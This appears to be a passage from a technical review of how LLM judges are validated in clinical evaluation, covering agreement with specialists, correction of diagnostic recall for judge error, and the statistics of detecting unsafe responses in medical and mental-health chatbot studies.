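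The table shows how closely each of them followed the original specialists.

| Quality scored | Rank correlation: jury | Rank correlation: second panel | Kappa: jury | Kappa: second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Alternative diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

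The jury did better in every row, a strong result for a method that costs far less than specialists. But its lead is large in rank correlation and small in kappa, especially for diagnosis and safety. A likely reason is that the jury scored about one point lower than the specialists on average, which lowers kappa but need not affect rank correlation. The jury's score was also an average of three scores, which reduces noise and tends to raise correlation.

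The second panel's figures are uncertain because they rest on only 30 cases. A rough 95% confidence interval for its rank correlation of 0.40 on diagnosis runs from 0.05 to 0.67, almost up to the jury's 0.68. Comparing the jury and the second panel on the same 30 cases would be fairer. For now, the claim that the jury followed the specialists at least as well as the second panel did is better supported than the claim that it did much better.

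Following the specialists is only worthwhile if they are right. The researchers picked the 20 cases on which the AI models disagreed most with the specialists and asked the most senior physicians to diagnose them again. Against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten AI models scored higher than the original specialists, although the lead was clear for only two. The senior physicians had seen both sides' diagnoses, which may have influenced them, and cases chosen for extreme disagreement will contain unusually many specialist errors. We can therefore infer little about the other 280 cases. The result does show that a model can lose points, and a judge can wrongly mark it down, because the reference label is wrong.

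### Comparing a judge with a held-out human

Many studies claim that a judge matches or beats humans because it agrees with the human majority more often than humans agree with one another. This comparison favours the judge, because the majority's verdict is less noisy than a single expert's. In the earlier table of hypothetical experts, a judge exactly as accurate as one expert agrees with the majority 74% of the time, while two experts agree with each other only 68% of the time.

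The remedy is a matched human baseline. Researchers leave out one human at a time, compare that person's ratings with the combined ratings of the others, and compare the judge's ratings with the same kind of combined ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to three sets of human ratings in software engineering. In one set, six people rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) explained the reason for the change. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-4 and the humans, with the messages grouped by how far apart the six ratings were.

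| Messages | Share | GPT-4 with the median rating | Humans with one another | Held-out human with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Ratings identical | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratings one point apart | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Ratings further apart | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On all messages, GPT-4 appears to beat the humans, 0.75 to 0.69, but it falls slightly behind the matched baseline of 0.78. On the disputed half, its apparent lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, which could be due to chance. GPT-4's weakest result, which the overall figure does not show, is on the messages that all six people rated identically. The human figure there is 1.00 by definition. When He and colleagues excluded the held-out person's rating from the grouping, the human figure fell to 0.76, but GPT-4 was still significantly behind.

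Even with a matched baseline, selecting items on which people disagree puts those people at a disadvantage. Suppose we pick yes/no items on which two doctors gave opposite answers. The doctors' agreement on these items is zero by construction, while any third party, even one answering at random, agrees with one or the other of them on every item.

This effect can be large. On the code summaries whose completeness the raters disputed most, GPT-4 Turbo beat the matched baseline by 0.43. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to determine which summaries counted as disputed. The human also beat the baseline, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, so such a lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

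Newer models brought little improvement. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 to 0.64 on the reasons in commit messages, below GPT-4's 0.75. They were given instructions that earlier researchers had written for older models, so better instructions might help. The main exceptions were two systems that combine several verdicts, which matched the human baseline on code readability.

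For readers who want a single number, the study proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement. For each item, let D be the average distance between the judge's score and the individual human scores, C the average distance between the humans' own scores, and R the average distance between the human scores and a score drawn at random from all the ratings. Then

Human-Ceiling Agreement = sum of w(R − D) / sum of w(R − C)

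where the weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative. A judge no better than random scoring gets 0, and one as close to the humans as they are to one another gets 1. If all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, an item that three people all rate 5 has a weight of 2, while one that they rate 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of zero. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on the reasons in commit messages.

This is a sensible way to rank judges, but a judge's decisions on items with zero weight don't affect its score. In safety work, those may be the responses that most need attention. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each level of human agreement alongside the overall score, and having people judge disputed items.

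### Six judges on German clinical texts

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, applied several of these checks to medicine. They tested six open-weight models on four sets of documents from a German university hospital. Clinical experts provided all the reference labels. The judges scored summaries of reports and nursing notes, chose between discharge summaries, and looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. No combination of model and instructions was reliable across all three tasks.

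On summaries of reports, every judge was further from the experts' median score than the human benchmark of 0.53 points. On nursing notes, most judges were about as close as the humans, but this may be partly because the benchmark there was looser, at 0.82 points. Choosing between discharge summaries was harder for the judges, as none reached the overall human accuracy of 0.91 and all six favoured model-written summaries over human-written ones.

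The audit also reports that judges and experts differ most where the experts agree most, but this depends on the measure. It holds for the scored summaries when the audit compares the full distribution of the judge's scores with that of the experts' scores, a comparison that is strictest when the experts are unanimous. However, the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' median fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose.

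Pakull and colleagues replaced the expert panel with an LLM judge, which changed 57.2% of the categories on the rating scales, reversed 41.7% of the winners in comparisons and missed 10.2% of clinical errors. The last figure is for the best error detector in the audit, a version of Qwen3 with a recall of 0.90. The worst, Google's medical model MedGemma, missed 87% of the errors under one set of instructions (a recall of 0.13).

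Overall agreement with the experts would have been a poor guide to choosing a judge for finding errors. The judge with the highest recall, a version of Qwen3, had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts, at 0.52 on Gwet's AC1 compared with a median of about 0.84. A variant of the same model that reasons before it answers raised fewer false alarms, but its recall was only 0.62.

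## Diagnostic recall

Diagnostic recall is the share of true diagnoses that a system names. The judge that checks the system's answers also has a recall, which is the share of correct diagnoses that it accepts as correct. Calling the judge's recall "sensitivity" is less confusing. In safety evaluation, however, "recall" usually describes the judge rather than the system.

Suppose a system diagnoses 100 patients who have one disease each, and gets 60 of them right.

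| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

The system's true recall is 0.60. The judge accepts 57 of the 60 correct diagnoses (a sensitivity of 0.95) and rejects 36 of the 40 wrong ones (a specificity, or recall for wrong diagnoses, of 0.90). A paper would report a recall of 0.61, the share of all diagnoses that the judge accepted.

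Diagnostic systems often return a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Recall@1 is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis comes first, and Recall@5 is the share in which it appears in the top five. *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, a scoping review, lists this measure as top-k accuracy.

Many patients have several diagnoses at once, so recall is the share of true diagnoses that the system names. Researchers can either pool the diagnoses of all patients or calculate recall for each patient and average the results. If a system names 10 of one patient's 20 diagnoses and both of another patient's two, the pooled recall is 12 of 22, or 0.55, while the average is 0.75. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test based on emergency department visits, reports both.

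### Deciding whether two diagnoses match

A program that compares text would treat "CAD" and "coronary artery disease" as different diagnoses. Comparing diagnostic codes can also fail because several codes can be correct for the same disease, which is why *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* used an LLM judge. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) point out in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* that grouping codes into categories creates new errors. One common scheme puts type 1 and type 2 diabetes without complications in the same category, so confusing them would count as correct, although it is a serious mistake.

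Answers can also be broader or narrower than the reference label. *DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test of diagnosis from brain and spine images, handles this by scoring each case from 0 to 3. In one case the patient had a bilateral medial medullary infarction, a stroke on both sides of the lower brainstem. The full diagnosis earns 3 points, the same diagnosis without "bilateral" earns 2, and "brainstem infarct" earns 1. When the researchers compared judges, they counted a score of 2 or more as acceptable. A cut-off of 3 would lower a system's recall even if its answers stayed the same.

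How specific a diagnosis has to be depends on its use. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) describe a model that recognized Cornelia de Lange syndrome but chose the wrong subtype. Under the judge's rules, this was a miss. Scoring it that way is reasonable if the aim is to identify the responsible gene, but the same diagnosis could be good enough for deciding which specialist the patient should see.

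*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tests AI agents on emergency visits for chest pain. A discharge summary lists every problem the hospital treated, so a judge can easily match the wrong diagnosis. It has to find the entry that explains the chest pain and give no credit for unrelated conditions. On 400 lists of diagnoses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.74 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.53 for the best measure based on word overlap. A correlation of 0.74 still leaves many differences between the judge's scores and the physicians'.

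Simpler matching tasks have produced higher agreement. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), a judge agreed with the consensus of three physicians on every case they checked, while individual physicians agreed with it 92.67% of the time on average. For *EarlyDx*, the judge pairs each predicted diagnosis with at most one true diagnosis, so a vague answer can't earn credit more than once. A manual review of 100 patients' lists found the same number of matches as the judge in 94 of them. A second judge found the same number as the first in 89.7% of 6,975 lists, although two judges can reach the same number by matching different diagnoses.

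Even if a judge matches diagnoses to the patient's record perfectly, its verdicts are only as accurate as the record. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, physicians reviewed 181 of an AI agent's diagnoses, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 167 (92.3%). In 4.4% of the reviewed cases, the physicians considered the agent's diagnosis valid although it differed from the one in the record.

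### How judge errors change the count

A judge accepts most correct diagnoses and some wrong ones. If R is the system's true recall, then

observed recall = R × sensitivity + (1 − R) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the share of all cases in which the judge accepts a correct diagnosis, and the second is the share in which it accepts a wrong one. For the judge above, the sum is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61. For a stricter judge, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98, it would be 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.52.

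| True recall | Observed by lenient judge (0.95, 0.90) | Observed by strict judge (0.85, 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

When true recall is 0.60, the lenient and strict judges have similar overall accuracy (93% and 90%), but their reported recalls differ by nine percentage points. The lenient judge's reported recall is close to the true value only because its false positives and false negatives almost cancel out. For a system with a true recall of 0.20, which is realistic for very hard cases, it would overstate recall by a third. Both judges also understate differences between systems, because the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 for the lenient judge and 0.83 for the strict one.

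If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for R:

R = (observed recall + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.61 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.60 for the lenient judge and (0.52 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.83 = 0.60 for the strict judge. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges.

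Researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates from cases that experts have labelled, and a small sample makes the corrected recall imprecise. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.90 come from the 100 patients in the first table. Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06 for a corrected recall of 0.60, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other cases. With a sensitivity and specificity of only 0.75, the interval would be about ±0.17, because the correction divides by a smaller number. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts correct and wrong diagnoses equally often, and no correction is possible.

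The correction also fails if the judge's error rates on the labelled sample don't apply to the system under test. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the system's output, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. That condition is hard to meet, because a judge is more likely to accept some wrong answers than others.

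Suppose the lenient judge's error rates were measured on system A, which has a true recall of 0.60. System B has a true recall of only 0.57, but the judge accepts 20% of its wrong answers, which are often near misses, compared with 10% of system A's. The judge's verdicts give system B a recall of 0.63. Correcting this with the error rates from system A gives 0.62, so system B still seems better than system A.

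*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data, though for multiple-choice questions rather than diagnoses. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying the same error rates to both models could produce a confident estimate that favoured the wrong one.

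It is safer to have experts label a sample of every system's answers. Fiedler also tested PPI++, which takes the share of correct answers in such a sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts differ between the sample and the full set. PPI++ was more stable in simulations, but it loses much of the saving in expert time that a shared correction offers.

### Radiology cases and a judge with unknown error types

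Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, tested 16 models on case reports from Eurorad, a teaching library run by the European Society of Radiology. They started with 4,827 reports and used Llama-3-70B to remove those that mentioned the diagnosis, which left 1,933. Each model read a patient's history and a written description of the images, then named the three most likely diagnoses. Llama-3-70B judged whether the correct diagnosis was among the three, so the metric is Recall@3.

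Three radiologists checked 140 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 123 (88%). They agreed with one another on all 20 responses they had in common, which suggests that the task was clear and that most of the 17 disagreements were the judge's mistakes.

However, the study doesn't divide those 17 errors into correct diagnoses that the judge rejected and wrong ones that it accepted, and the corrected recall depends heavily on that split. Suppose 80 of the 140 responses were actually correct. If all 17 errors were wrong diagnoses that the judge accepted, its specificity was 0.72, and an observed recall of 73.2% corrects to 63%. If all 17 were correct diagnoses that it rejected, its sensitivity was 0.79, and the recall corrects to 93%. The true recall is probably between these extremes, but the published interval for the 73.2% result is only ±2.5 points.

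Kim and colleagues allowed for the judge's errors in that interval, which would otherwise have been about ±2.0 points. But their method leaves the estimate unchanged and treats the errors as random noise that shrinks as the number of cases grows, whereas systematic errors do not shrink with more cases.

The judge, Llama-3-70B, was also one of the 16 models evaluated. It came second with the 73.2% above, behind GPT-4o with 79.6%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but many studies still report a judge's accuracy as a single figure. The researchers could have reported sensitivity and specificity using the same 140 labels.

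### Rare diseases and four ways of counting

Nguyen and colleagues checked their results more thoroughly. They built liteOdyssey, which gives a language model a written diagnostic procedure and access to medical databases, and compared it with the same model without either. The cases came from two public collections and from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whose illnesses doctors had been unable to diagnose.

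The main judge was a DeepSeek model that received the true disease, its alternative names and the system's ranked list. Claude Sonnet rescored the runs in which DeepSeek models made the diagnoses, so that no judge graded diagnoses from its own model family. A program also checked whether the system had given the disease's exact code in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic conditions. Physicians reviewed a sample of the network's cases.

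On the 370 cases of LIRICAL, one of the public collections, liteOdyssey's Recall@1 was 58.6% according to the judge and 55.9% by exact code match. The baseline model scored 35.1% and 34.3%. The totals don't show whether the ten extra cases that the judge credited to liteOdyssey were correct diagnoses with faulty codes or wrong diagnoses that the judge accepted. But liteOdyssey led by more than 20 points on both measures, so its advantage doesn't depend on the judge accepting wrong diagnoses.

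The next table covers only cases that the researchers had not used to develop the system.

| Cases and measure | liteOdyssey: judge | liteOdyssey: exact code | Baseline: judge | Baseline: exact code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRICAL, Recall@1 | 57.5% | 54.4% | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| LIRICAL, Recall@5 | 71.9% | 71.2% | 50.9% | 47.8% |
| Network patients, Recall@1 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Network patients, Recall@5 | 29.9% | 29.9% | 23.7% | 21.7% |

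The judge's tolerance raised liteOdyssey's score more than the baseline's in the first row, but raised the baseline's more in the other three. Among the network's patients, liteOdyssey's lead in Recall@5 was 6.2 points when scored by the judge and 8.2 when scored by exact code. Applying a single correction to both systems would therefore be risky, although the systems rank in the same order in every row.

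Two physicians scored 240 lists of diagnoses for 120 patients, from 0 (nothing close) to 5 (the exact diagnosis), without knowing which system had produced each list. They gave different scores to 66 lists, and a third physician settled those. Weighted kappa was still 0.909, so most of the differences must have been small.

When the results were weighted to represent the network's 515 patients, the physicians found the exact diagnosis in 31.8% of liteOdyssey's lists and 26.6% of the baseline's. The judge's Recall@5 was almost the same, at 31.8% and 25.6%. Including "very close" diagnoses would have raised the physicians' figures to 41.1% and 35.0%, so the definition of a match affected the results more than whether the judge or the physicians assessed the lists.

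The judge's totals matched the physicians' more closely than its individual verdicts did. Physicians agreed with the judge on 86 to 87% of the lists for which it reported high confidence, and on fewer of the others. Errors in opposite directions must have largely cancelled out, which may not happen with another system. Because agreement was lower on uncertain verdicts, sending those to a physician may be an easy way to improve the results.

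### Judges that agree with one another more than with a person

A second LLM judge is a weaker check than a physician. For *DDx-TRACE*, three LLM judges, a rule-based program and a human reference scorer graded the same answers. They graded the diagnosis, its location in the body, the list of alternatives and the diagnoses the model considered along the way. The table shows average agreement on whether each of these was acceptable.

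| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.741 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.914 | | 0.921 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.940 | 0.921 | | 0.737 |
| Rule-based program | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.648 |

The LLM judges were closer to the human reference than the rule-based program was, which supports using them. But Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other on 94% of verdicts, while each differed from the human reference on about 26%. Since every verdict is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable", both judges must have differed from the reference on the same 23% or so of verdicts. If their differences from the reference were independent, this overlap would be about 7%. Some of the shared differences may be due to mistakes in the human reference, but replacing one of these two judges with the other would hardly have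 changed the results.

### Hospital patients with many diagnoses

Sarvari and Al-fagih used 1,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records. The patients had an average of 14.4 diagnostic codes each. Language models suggested diagnoses from each record, and a judge sorted every true code into one of three groups. A code was a hit if the model had named it or something closely related, a miss if the model should have named it but didn't, and "noninferable" if the record didn't contain enough information. Sarvari and Al-fagih call recall the "hit rate" and calculate it as hits divided by hits plus misses.

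The third group is sensible, since nobody can diagnose an irregular heartbeat without a heart tracing. But it lets the judge decide which cases count in the denominator as well as the numerator. Suppose a system has 5,000 hits and 400 misses, a hit rate of 92.6%. If a different judge calls 300 of those misses noninferable, the rate rises to 98.0% even though the system has no more hits. The correction formula can't account for this because it assumes a fixed set of cases.

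The results for one version of GPT-4o show how much the judge mattered. Each row gives a single run.

| Judge | Hits | Hits and misses | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6,802 | 6,835 | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,008 | 5,386 | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with normal ranges for laboratory tests | 4,961 | 5,411 | 91.7% |

The last two rows show grades for the same answers, so the judge's access to the normal ranges explains the whole difference between them. The study doesn't specify whether GPT-4 Turbo also graded those answers, but the examples show that it was lenient. It credited one model with ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, because the model had mentioned mild heart failure and heart failure can cause irregular rhythms. GPT-4.1 judged that the tachycardia couldn't be inferred because the record contained no heart tracing. GPT-4 Turbo also counted some codes for social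 circumstances, such as unemployment, as hits.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4o scored at least 99.3% and o3-mini scored 98.7%. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, o3-mini ranked higher, scoring 96.6% to GPT-4o's 93.0%.

Sarvari and Al-fagih assumed that the judge made no mistakes when they calculated their confidence intervals. The interval for GPT-4o's 93.0% is ±0.4 points, but changing the judge moved the result by more than six points. No clinician reviewed the verdicts in this study, although three doctors had assessed the method in earlier work. GPT-4.1 was probably the better judge, as the researchers argue, but its stricter verdicts do not prove it.

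One of the study's main findings also depended on the judge. Giving GPT-4o the normal laboratory ranges raised its hit rate from 91.7% to 92.5%, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the judge had the ranges too. The judge may have needed them to recognize correct diagnoses, or it may have favoured answers based on the same document it had been given. A review by clinicians could distinguish the two explanations.

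### What diagnostic recall leaves out

Recall does not penalize wrong extra diagnoses. If a patient has five conditions and a system lists 40, including all five, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.125. A doctor who followed up every suggestion would order many needless tests. Recall@5 limits the problem by fixing the length of the list, but in one of their prompts Sarvari and Al-fagih asked for as many potential diagnoses as possible. In another, they asked for three alternatives to each main diagnosis, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes counted an alternative as a hit.

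They didn't report precision because hospital billing codes omit some real conditions, so a diagnosis missing from the codes may be right. Clinicians could still review a random sample of these extra diagnoses and estimate how many the record supports. *EarlyDx* reports both precision and recall, measured against its reference list of diagnoses.

Recall also gives every diagnosis the same weight. All else being equal, a system that misses ten cases of mild anaemia has the same recall as one that misses ten blood clots in the lungs. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* marks whether each patient's condition is time-critical, so researchers could report recall for urgent conditions separately. They should then also measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on urgent cases, since its error rates may differ there.

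A system can also name the right disease for poor reasons. In *DDx-TRACE*, models start with only a patient's history and have to request scans. Physicians had marked which scans were essential. The best model on this measure both saw all the essential scans and then reached a sufficiently correct diagnosis in only 30.9% of cases. In one case, GPT-5.4 mini received full marks for diagnosing a malformation of the lower spine without having seen the relevant MRI scans. For this reason, some researchers ask judges to score reasoning and safety separately from the diagnosis, as Bassett and colleagues did with their jury.

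## Detecting unsafe responses

Evaluators usually consider a missed unsafe response worse than a false alarm, because the missed response may harm someone, while a false alarm may take a reviewer only a few minutes. If a miss does 50 times as much damage as a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 50 false alarms to catch one more unsafe response. A judge that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe should then flag any response whose probability is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

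### Giving serious misses more weight

As with diagnoses, ordinary recall counts every miss equally, however dangerous. Severity-weighted recall gives each unsafe response a weight that reflects how much harm it could do:

severity-weighted recall = total weight of unsafe responses caught / total weight of all unsafe responses

Suppose two judges each catch 40 of 50 unsafe responses.

| Severity | Weight | Unsafe responses | Judge A catches | Judge B catches |
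|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Moderate | 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Severe | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both judges have a recall of 0.80, but judge B misses every severe case. Severity-weighted recall is 0.92 for judge A (115 of 125) and 0.56 for judge B (70 of 125). With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the figures would be 0.87 and 0.73, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the weights. Reporting recall separately for each level of severity avoids the need for weights. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) takes this approach and reports misses of the most harmful errors alongside false alarms.

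Some evaluations instead combine several measures into one weighted score. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests systems that check cancer treatment recommendations, gives the largest weight (0.30) to avoiding false approval of an unsupported therapy. Changing any weight by 0.05 left the ranking of the systems unchanged, but a larger change, such as doubling the weight on false approvals, might alter it.

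A combined score can also hide a single dangerous miss. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) gives the example of a pre-surgery assessment that overlooks the patient's exposure to bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make anaesthesia dangerous. It recommends that evaluators justify their weights with evidence and check that a good result on one measure can't offset a bad result on a more important one. Capping the score whenever the system misses a critical risk helps only if the judge notices the miss.

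### What to report with recall

Recall and precision don't fully describe a judge unless specificity or the share of unsafe items is also known. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts labelled 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not. The judge's recall was 91.5 to 95.2% and its precision 78.7 to 93.8%, depending on whose labels served as the reference. Judges with figures like these can differ widely in specificity if they were tested on sets with different shares of unsafe items.

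| | Mostly harmful set | Mostly harmless set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful dialogues | 75 | 25 |
| Harmful dialogues caught | 70 | 23 |
| False alarms | 12 | 4 |
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The first judge raises a false alarm on almost half of the harmless dialogues, but its precision is still high because there are so few of them. To predict precision in real use, we need all three of the other figures:

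precision = recall × unsafe share / (recall × unsafe share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − unsafe share))

If only 1% of real dialogues are harmful, precision falls to about 2% for the first judge and 15% for the second.

Specificity also depends on which harmless responses are in the test. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges easily distinguished refusals from harmful replies but greatly overrated the harmfulness of useless ones. One judge gave an average harmfulness score of 0.96 out of 1 to empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide", even though its instructions were to treat them as harmless. A test whose harmless items are all refusals would therefore overstate such a judge's specificity.

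### How much a few unsafe cases can show

Catching every unsafe case is weak evidence of high recall when there are only a few cases. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, describes a judge that caught all eight responses that most clinicians considered unsafe, although its specificity was only 0.55. A judge with true recall r catches all of n unsafe cases with probability rⁿ. A judge with a recall of 63% would therefore catch all eight 2.5% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval for the recall of the judge in the study runs from 63% to 100%.

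The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating an upper limit on the miss rate when a test finds no misses. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n unsafe cases is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. Zero misses in 100 unsafe cases is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%. This limit is slightly less strict than the interval above because it puts the whole 5% error probability on one side, and it is too rough for fewer than about 30 cases.

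The table gives the lower end of the 95% interval when a judge catches every unsafe case.

| Unsafe cases, all caught | Lower limit on recall | Responses to review if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 600 |
| 8 | 63% | 800 |
| 30 | 88% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 96% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 99% | 30,000 |

Testers can reduce the work by selecting responses that are more likely to be unsafe, such as replies to riskier questions. They must not base the selection on the judge's verdicts, because the sample would then leave out many of the unsafe responses the judge misses. The judge's precision will be higher on a sample with more unsafe responses than in ordinary use, but the formula above can correct for this.

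### Suicide risk in 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to audit real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by a company that employs four of the paper's six authors. The judge looked for current signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in users' messages, not for unsafe replies from Ash. Clinicians then checked whether Ash had offered crisis resources such as a hotline. The paper includes the judge's instructions but does not name the model.

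The judge read each conversation four times. Ash has a separate safety classifier, and clinicians reviewed only the conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive verdicts needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Flags the classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 |
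| Flags clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Cases clinicians confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

Clinicians reviewed 344 of the 800 flags and confirmed 80. The researchers raised the threshold in December because reviewing the September flags had taken more time than the clinicians could sustain. The share of reviewed flags that clinicians confirmed then rose from 16% to 51%. Ash had not failed to offer help in any of the September conversations with only one or two positive verdicts, which supports the change. But the higher threshold may miss users at risk whom Ash happened to help.

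The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of 800 conversations. The 800 include 264 in which clinicians found no risk and 456 that they did not review. Among users who were at risk, the failure rate was between 0.6% (3 of 536), if all 456 unreviewed conversations involved risk, and 3.8% (3 of 80), if none did. The lower end is more plausible because two systems had flagged each of the 456.

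The best evidence about the judge comes from a random sample of 600 conversations. Clinicians who did not know the judge's verdicts found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of them (1%). With the three-of-four threshold, the judge flagged all six and five of the other 594. Its recall was 100% (95% interval 54% to 100%), its specificity was 99.2% (589 of 594) and its precision was 55% (6 of 11). The low rate of false alarms is well established, but six cases are too few to establish recall. If only one conversation in 1,000 involved risk, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 11%.

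Ash had offered crisis resources in all six cases. Stamatis and colleagues apply the rule of three to all 600 conversations and put the failure rate below 0.5%, but 99% of those conversations involved no risk. With no failures among six users at risk, the failure rate for such users could still be as high as 46%.

They also estimate that the whole set of 20,000 contained at most about 5.5 failures, by dividing the three known failures by the lower limit on the judge's recall. This assumes that Ash failed no more often in the cases the judge missed than in the ones it caught. That may not be true, because signs of risk that are too subtle for the judge may well be too subtle for Ash too.

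In a separate part of the study, GPT-4o judged whether each chatbot reply was harmful, but the paper reports no comparison of those judgments with clinicians' labels. Li and colleagues also cite the study for agreement, consistency and diagnostic recall, but its strongest evidence concerns only safety detection, meaning the detection of users at risk. The study used the four runs to set a threshold, and the 97% agreement it reports was between clinicians.

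### Two misses among five inaccurate answers

When a kind of error is rare, a judge that detects it poorly can still look excellent if its score also counts all the other responses. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all 12,000 answers, and a panel of four specialists determined the correct scores for a random sample of 1,200.

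| Judge's score | Panel: inaccurate | Panel: incomplete | Panel: accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 3 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| Incomplete | 0 | 16 | 88 | 104 |
| Accurate | 2 | 10 | 1,067 | 1,079 |
| Total | 5 | 29 | 1,166 | 1,200 |

The judge scored two of the five inaccurate answers in the sample as accurate, a miss rate of 40%. The paper reports a "negligible critical miss rate" of 0.17% because it divides those two misses by all 1,200 answers. The judge's recall for inaccurate answers was 60%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 95%. Five cases are far too few to establish whether the judge is safe to rely on.

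Also counting incomplete answers gives a firmer result. The judge caught 22 of 34 deficient answers, a recall of 0.65, and 22 of its 121 flags were correct, a precision of 0.18. Its specificity was 0.92. The judge agreed with the panel on 90.5% of scores, but a judge that called every answer accurate would have agreed on 97.2%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the table, is only 0.23.

The low precision also weakens one of the paper's main findings, that models expressed high confidence in most of their "safety-critical errors". The judge alone identified those errors among the 12,000 answers. Of the 17 answers in the sample that the judge rated inaccurate, the panel found only 3 inaccurate and considered 11 fully accurate.

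The panel's labels were not independent of the judge either. Three radiologists first scored the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, but the panel then read its explanations when settling disagreements. This helped in at least one case, where a model's answer to a patient contained the phrase "no serious fractures" although the report described four broken ribs. Two of the three radiologists had scored the answer as accurate, and all three changed their scores to inaccurate after reading the judge's explanation. But the procedure can't reveal errors that both the judge and the radiologists missed, so the judge's true recall may be lower than the figure in the table.

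### Replies to users with delusions

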